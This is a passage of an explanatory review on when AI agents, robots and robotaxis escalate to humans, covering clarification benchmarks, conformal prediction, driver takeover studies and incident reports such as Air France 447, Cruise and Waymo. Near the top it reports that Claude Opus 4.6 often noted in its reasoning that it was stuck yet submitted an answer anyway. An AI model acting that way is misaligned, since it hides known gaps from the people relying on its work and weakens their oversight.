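| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, had to ask | Gaps asked about | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
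| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The scores are so low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of noticing each gap, independently of the others, it will notice all four gaps in a four-gap task only 14% of the time. The GPT models seldom asked. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised more often that it was stuck, but in 45% of one category of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its answer anyway. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught those cases.

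Asking about everything is not a solution, because it wastes the person's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore scored agents on both the share of gaps they asked about and the share of their questions that were relevant, using the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 · (share of gaps) · (share of questions) / (share of gaps + share of questions)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps gets 80% on the first measure and 8% on the second, for a combined score of 15%.

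They used a similar reward to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. Each relevant question earned 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and the model received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. But all these gaps were ordinary missing details with a known answer, such as what "quick" means, so an agent trained this way may still fail to recognise a new kind of danger.

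### Conformal prediction

A robot can also decide when to ask for help without a trustworthy estimate of its own accuracy. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next step. Its language models are long outdated, but conformal prediction, the statistical method it uses to decide when to ask, works with any model.

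Take a robot that receives the instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model lists up to four possible actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so engineers first calibrate the system:

1. They collect scenarios for which people have marked the right option. Suppose there are 99.
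2. For each scenario, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. For a 90% success rate, they sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%. If only one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

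If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both remain options and the robot asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 85%, the robot goes ahead without asking.

The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the right option is still on the list. A poor model gets higher scores in calibration, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

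In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its tasks, against a target of 75%. Without help it completed 38%. It asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials. In a kitchen, a mobile robot chose acceptable plans 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot could still fail to carry it out.

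The method needs test cases that resemble the calibration cases, and unfamiliar situations by definition do not. Even if conditions do not change, the guarantee holds only on average. If one trip in a hundred is icy, a car could meet a 90% target while choosing wrongly on every icy trip.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate also requires many calibration scenarios. With N scenarios, the method cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(N+1) unless the robot keeps every option and always asks for help. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, so the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about one in 400. A guarantee of one in a million would require 999,999 scenarios. Labelling 400 scenarios took about four hours for tasks with several steps, so labelling a million at that rate would take about 10,000 hours.

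Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, tried to relax the assumption by recalibrating during use. Their robot predicts a range of actions that an expert might take, and asks when the range becomes too wide. Whenever the expert acts, the robot adjusts the width q of the range:

new q = q + (γ/p) · (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and α is the tolerated share of misses. γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the chance of getting feedback at that moment. If α is 10%, one miss widens the range as much as nine successes narrow it, so in the long run about one action in ten falls outside it. This holds for any sequence of events, even if conditions change.

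In a simulated task, the expert suddenly began to put a cup in a different place. The share of time the expert was in control rose from about 20% to about 60% with this method, but only to about 30% with a common alternative in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead, the two methods performed about equally well. The robot learns that something has changed only from the expert's corrections, so if nobody corrects it before its first dangerous action, it adjusts too late.

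### New surroundings and a new helper

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, YRC-Bench, in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. An agent first learns to do a task well by itself, such as finding its way through small mazes or stacking coloured blocks. In the test it faces bigger mazes, harder levels or different colours, and for the first time it can hand control to an expert, another program. It has to settle its rule for when to ask for help before seeing the new conditions or the expert.

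To choose a rule, the researchers simulated the test in the training environment. They trained a deliberately weak version of the agent, used the fully trained agent as its expert, and kept the rule that worked best for this pair. They then compared 23 methods in 19 environments. Some asked when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, some used a detector of out-of-distribution inputs, and one asked at random at a rate chosen in the simulated test.

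No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence clearly outperformed the detector in 10. A program that trained on the test conditions with the expert present did much better in 10 environments, which shows that better rules exist, but a designer preparing for unforeseen events cannot train that way.

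The success of random asking is no reason to trust it against rare dangers. Danesh and colleagues scored each method by its average reward, minus a penalty for using the expert's time. An agent that asks at random in 30% of its steps gets expert help in that share of ordinary steps, which can raise its average considerably. But if a single step is fatal unless the expert takes it, the agent has a 70% chance of taking that step alone.

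The helper may also be another AI model. Shaikh tested this with two small programming models on 257 tasks. The smaller model solved 62% alone and the larger one 81%. A program monitored the smaller model's uncertainty as it wrote and handed the task to the larger one when success looked unlikely. This raised the share solved to 75% with about as much generated text as the smaller model used by itself, because the program cut off many failing answers early. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding whether to hand over the task took about 40% more text for the same result.

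The larger model failed 19% of all tasks but 44% of those the smaller model failed (43 of 97). These 43 are common-cause failures, like those of the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A designer who put the larger model's overall success rate of 81% into the cost rule would overestimate how often it succeeds on the tasks where the smaller model needs help.

Shaikh also simulated failures that looked like successes to the program. As their share of all failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86% and the rate of asking fell from 47% to 37%. Someone who judged the system by its number of requests would have thought it needed less help. The experiment with real models used one pair, one set of tasks and one run, so its exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

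### Several agents and one person

The cost rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one detail. It can ask the person, search old records, or continue with work that does not depend on that detail.

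A failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the records contain the detail, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the next one succeeds is 17%, because the detail is probably not in the records.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the person can answer while it works. But its question can delay another agent that has nothing else to do. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent without looking at the whole queue is always best. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask.

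The model assumes the person's answers are always right and the agents know the chances of finding each detail. It covers delays to office work, such as purchasing, but not dangers that could worsen while an agent waits. A queue-based price could be harmful for robotaxis in a power cut. At a ratio of one to four, a long queue that triples the cost of a question would lower the confidence threshold from 75% to 25%, so a car with 30% confidence would act without asking.

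### How long people take

Most experiments on how people respond concern drivers who let the car drive and must take over when it asks. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. A review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), cites an analysis of 520 published average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

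Studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees, when the car may still be far from safe. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. They also stress that its figures are group averages, so some individuals took much longer.

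Those slow drivers matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. For example, if the times follow a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), seven seconds' warning is more than twice the average time. About 1.8% of drivers would still be too late, or about 180 in 10,000 requests.

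*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The request to take over came only about half a second before the cars drifted out of their lane. Hardly any driver could respond in that time, so the request was useless as a fallback.

Giving drivers more warning helps up to a point. With very little time, they react fast but badly, often steering or braking too much. With more time, they take over more slowly and smoothly. Even more time brings little benefit, and a driver who sees no problem yet may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. That would suit events the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway, but in an unforeseen event the car may be unable to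 estimate how much time is left.

A remote assistant's situation is different because the car keeps driving or stops while it waits for a response. The delay on the radio link is usually a smaller problem than the time a person needs to take over. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) treats 150 milliseconds as a moderate delay for mobile networks. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 2 metres in that time, but 38 metres in the 2.72 seconds that an average driver needs to take over. Someone in a control centre may need longer, because a driver already knows which street the car is in.

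### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people often do badly in this role. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave an operator the cases they found too difficult. Because the machine does the ordinary work, the operator also loses the practice that once built the skill to deal with difficult cases. As the automation improves, the remaining cases become rarer and stranger.

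The operator has to watch a machine that nearly always works. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for long when almost nothing happens.

Later work on control rooms and cars has similar findings. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect*, a study of mental workload, links too little work to errors through boredom, drowsiness and lapses of attention, and too much to fatigue and a narrowed focus. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, researchers interviewed Tesla owners, who found the older Autopilot relaxing on motorways. They found FSD Beta, an early version of Tesla's system for other roads, more tiring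 because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment. Many expected to be better at taking over when relaxed, but the researchers doubted this because other studies had found that too little mental work can make takeovers worse.

Waymo avoids the problem of watching for long periods because its remote staff only answer requests, but they start each request without having seen what led up to it. Sharing staff among many cars also keeps them in practice, but only for common requests. If 300 assistants share the work and a type of emergency occurs 30 times a year, each will handle it about once in ten years.

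### Training, alerts and displays

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual or there was no request. Drivers were also faster if they were not holding a device or looking at something else, and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were faster in urgent situations too, but drivers under time pressure also tend to react badly, so a shorter takeover time is not always an improvement.

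The evidence that practice helps is encouraging, but it mostly concerns a second takeover soon after the first, and a remote assistant might need a skill months after training. Companies could keep such skills fresh by regularly replaying recorded emergencies in a simulator. They could also send staff occasional test requests during ordinary shifts to measure how often they answer wrongly. This error rate is required to apply the cost rule and isn't available from the meta-analysis.

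Displays that show the reasons for a system's proposals may help people who supervise several machines. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on systems with such displays. In some, people chose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles or checked the plans for broken rules, which is close to what a remote assistant does. Results were generally better with systems that explained more, but they varied with the task.

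Displays can also help people keep track of what they have already checked. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), each participant oversaw four drones that searched for military targets, and could take pictures themselves if they thought a drone had missed something. The screen marked the reports the participant had already opened. Everyone in the experiment had these markings, so it does not show how much they helped.

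Bainbridge also recommended simulator practice, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Instructors can rehearse rare events with staff, such as a flooded street or a dead traffic signal. For unprecedented events, she thought operators should learn general strategies instead of fixed responses. For a remote assistant, that might mean keeping the car stopped until they understand the situation, and calling someone at the scene if the cameras do not show enough.

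## Incident reports: fallbacks and escalation in real use

Researchers can't put people in real danger to study how they take over from an automated system, so the best evidence about emergencies comes from investigations of real ones.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's three speed readings began to differ. The flight computers could not determine which was right, so they disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In its 2012 final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigator, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

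The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Within about two seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, one of them said that he had control. In most driving studies, this would count as an excellent takeover time. About ten seconds later, the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the airspeed readings. They needed only to keep the aircraft's normal pitch and engine power until the probes cleared, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

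A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later became misleading because its designers had programmed it to ignore the angle between the wings and the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots, since the angle sensors are unreliable at such low speeds. With the nose high, the measured speed fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again. Like the monitor that blanked the displays on American Airlines Flight 903, the stall warning worked as specified in a situation its designers had considered implausible.

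The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation removes the practice people need to handle the cases it leaves to them. The BEA recommended regular training in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude. The pilots and the computers also relied on the same blocked probes, so the pilots had no better information about their speed. Within months of the crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace that type of probe.

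### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull out of traffic, its fallback manoeuvre, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car made the manoeuvre because its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software's rule after a side collision was to clear the lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of one camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because its diagnostics registered abnormal wheel movement and treated it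 as a vehicle fault.

The software's response would have been sensible after a light scrape, when a car is usually safer for everyone at the roadside than in a traffic lane, but the software had misidentified the event. A fallback that depends on a diagnosis can fail when the diagnosis is wrong, and an unexpected collision is a good reason to doubt the car's diagnosis. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

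The rule of asking for help when acting would risk more expected harm than waiting gives the same answer. Suppose that dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until somebody can look. The car should move only if it is at least 99.999% sure that nobody is underneath. Few perception systems could justify that much confidence right after a crash.

Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because it was over within seconds. The first video they received lasted about 14 seconds and ended before the car pulled over, so it did not show the most serious part of the event.

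Regulators had a similar problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said the company had not shown it the pullover at their first meeting. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Its lawyers' report found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging. Cruise later paid a federal safety penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. The California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

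In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was 5% to 39%. Road tests would probably not have revealed the fault, but engineers could have tested for it by staging a collision that left a dummy under the car.

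### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger outage, many cars requested checks at once. The resulting backlog delayed some responses, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service,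 directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in groups.

The requests indicate that the software at least sometimes had low confidence in its interpretation of the scene, so in that respect the escalation worked as designed. Each request might have been reasonable on its own. The fault was in the plan, which did not allow for so many requests at once.

Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but not how many cars got stuck, how many requests they made or how long the answers took. The success rate would be about 99% if 70 attempts failed and 91% if 700 did.

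The figure of 7,000 also makes the backlog a little puzzling. If the crossings took place over six hours and each required a two-minute answer, they would have kept about 39 people busy on average. Waymo later said it had about 70 remote staff on duty, though they serve other cities too and there may have been fewer in December. Staff might therefore have been able to handle an evenly spread load. Waymo describes a concentrated spike, which would explain the delays, but requests may also have taken longer than usual or come repeatedly from the same cars.

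Some stuck robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, rather than answer requests in the order they arrive. This is hard if the remote-assistance system handles each car as a separate case.

Waymo's main technical change was to send every car information about regional power cuts so that it could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters. Sending outage information is better than just making the cars ask for help less often, because it gives them a reason to be more confident. But as with anything sent to the whole fleet, an error in that information would reach every car.

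A dark junction may also have a police officer directing traffic, as many did that day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's two November recalls followed a collision at a junction controlled by an officer. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Software that crosses dark junctions more decisively still has to retain an officer's directions when the officer is out of view.

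### Closed freeway lanes

In San Francisco, the cars sent more requests for help than the staff could keep up with. On freeways in 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes, and there is no public record of them requesting help first.

The main source for the early incidents is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account. Rivers gives the later counts from the November recall. Together with press reports, they give this sequence:

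| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May |
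| June | No new incidents listed | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 6 November | A car appeared to try to pass a police traffic break near San Francisco | California cited the incident in its later order |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide |
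| 19 November | No new incidents listed | Waymo filed a recall that covers 4,488 vehicles |

Elliot Slade, a passenger during one of the May incidents, told ABC7 Los Angeles (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026) that about five minutes into a trip on Highway 101, the car went through the cones "and then sped up straight away". Police followed it. According to The Washington Times (2026), a company representative called the car, and Slade and his fiancée got out. These accounts do not establish whether the car, the passengers or the police prompted the call.

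According to Waymo's filing, the cars in April did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. For May, Waymo blames the software for giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The second fault would leave a car with no reason to ask for help with the zone, whereas the first is a bad decision about a zone the car has recognised. The filing does not specify which fault caused which incident, or whether any monitor raised an alarm.

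The June remedy covered both possibilities by improving the recognition of work zones and giving them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone, which is a useful fallback because it does not require certainty. Waymo also arranged for better information about planned closures and for more remote assistance after a car had entered a work zone. The closure information could help even a car that does not recognise the work zone, but only if someone has listed the closure.

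NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the same spring, describes an empty Waymo that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April. The fault was that a car could detect such water and slow down, but still might not stop. Fixing this required a different rule for what the car does after detecting a flood, rather than more training to recognise floods.

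*Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported Waymo's return to freeways in late July. By November, the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the 6 November update as an attempt to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and notes that three more cars drove past cones a few days later.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the entry of three cars into a work zone near Burlingame to 5 November, while the recall documents date an incident with three cars to 9 November. These may be two incidents or one with conflicting dates. The difference matters because only an incident after 6 November could show that the latest update had failed to prevent a repeat.

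### The police traffic break

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that a crew could remove debris, a procedure called a traffic break. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a passenger's video of a driverless Waymo edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo stayed behind them. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

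The car may have hesitated because its software registered the situation as unfamiliar, or equally because its planning software does this whenever a gap starts to close. It is impossible to tell which from a video shot outside the car, and Waymo has not published the internal records that could settle it. If the software treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, passing them would have been a normal manoeuvre, with no reason to request human help.

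Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because an officer who swerves across the lanes with lights flashing clearly doesn't want anyone to pass. This is the sort of general rule that Marron and colleagues recommend, since a driver can follow it without knowing what a traffic break is. Waymo's June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but according to its filing, that improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and there may have been nothing on Interstate 280 to suggest one.

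### California's response

California's order took effect on 11 November and became public on the 17th. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He noted that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents.

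Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It told ABC News that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). To resume freeway rides in California, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not said how long its review will take. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. When Rivers reported on 30 November, the company had no permanent fix for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary remedy.

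That remedy is a fallback for the whole fleet. Keeping the cars on city streets prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, even before anyone knows why they do it. Waymo loses some trips and others take longer, but its engineers get time to find the cause.

The recall documents list at least 24 incidents over the year, 15 of them on just three days. That makes it hard to accept Waymo's description of the November episodes, reported by Potter, as largely isolated. The clusters suggest that cars with the same software made the same mistake, possibly at the same closures. If several cars entered one closure in succession, an automatic warning from the first could have kept the others out.

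It is harder to tell whether the June remedy helped, because the number of closures the cars passed correctly is not public. There were 13 listed incidents in April and May and 11 between October and 9 November. The remedy may have removed most of the danger if the cars met five times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, but it may have done nothing if they met fewer. California did not need this comparison to act, because a few cars at speed among construction workers could be an unacceptable risk whether or not the incident rate had fallen.

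### New Horizons

On 4 July 2015, ten days before its scheduled Pluto flyby, NASA's New Horizons spacecraft stopped transmitting. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing pictures and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The fault-protection software switched to the backup computer, put the craft into safe mode and began sending information to Earth. Controllers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory regained contact after 81 minutes.

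Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so the controllers waited about nine hours to see the result of each command. The flyby sequence was due to start on 7 July, which left time for about seven such exchanges. The team worked through the holiday weekend to restore the main computer and resend the lost files, and finished in time. New Horizons missed about 30 observations and flew past Pluto on schedule on 14 July.

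NASA attributed the overload to a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the commands. Safe mode could work without anyone having foreseen that flaw, but the Cruise car had to identify the kind of collision before it could choose a safe response.

The people who took over also had advantages that the pilots of Air France 447 lacked. The spacecraft was stable, it sent them reliable information about its condition, and they had three days. They could test their commands on a simulator before sending them. None of this would have helped if the overload had come during the closest approach, when there was no time to wait for instructions from Earth. For that period the engineers had programmed the craft to recover by itself and continue its observations.

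### Which cases become public

A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible. The Cruise collision showed that pulling over is not always safer than staying put. Estimating how often such a failure happens also requires knowing how many times the same fallback worked.

Successful escalations are rarely reported publicly. A robotaxi that stops for ten seconds at some cones, gets an answer and drives on doesn't interest reporters or investigators. New Horizons is an exception because millions of people were waiting for its pictures.

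Public reports can consist mostly of failures even when escalation usually works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one escalation in 1,000 fails, and that half of the failures but only one in 100,000 of the successes become public. A million escalations then produce 500 reports of failure and about 10 of success, so 98% of the reports describe failures. If escalation were ten times more reliable, that share would still be 83%. The number of failure reports would fall from 500 to 50, but readers couldn't interpret that drop without knowing how many escalations there were and what share of failures became public.

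Air France 447 is one of the few cases in which investigators also looked for similar events that ended safely. In a 2009 interim report, the BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and for which it had enough data. All 13 crews kept control, so the crash does not show that pilots usually fail in this situation. But 13 flights are too few to show that failure is rare. Even a random sample of that size would rule out only failure rates above about 21% with 95% confidence, and this sample was not random because the BEA could study only events that had been reported and recorded well.

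Investigators also depend on what companies give them. Cruise's crash reports to the federal regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo wrote the explanation of causes in its own recall reports. A company has reasons to describe an incident as a narrow software fault that it has already fixed. It may also publicise only its successes, as when Waymo gave the number of dark traffic signals its cars had crossed but not the number of cars that got stuck.

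Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes and near misses. It reveals many events that would otherwise stay hidden, but reporting is voluntary, so NASA warns against using the reports to calculate how common an event is. Many airlines also analyse recorder data from their routine flights, and because these data include uneventful flights, they can be used to calculate how often an event occurs.

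Robotaxi companies could similarly publish how many requests their cars made, how many answers came too late and how many were wrong. Those figures would still leave out cars that should have asked but did not, as probably happened at some of the freeway closures. To find them, reviewers would have to watch a random sample of ordinary drives, including those in which neither the car nor anyone else reported a problem.
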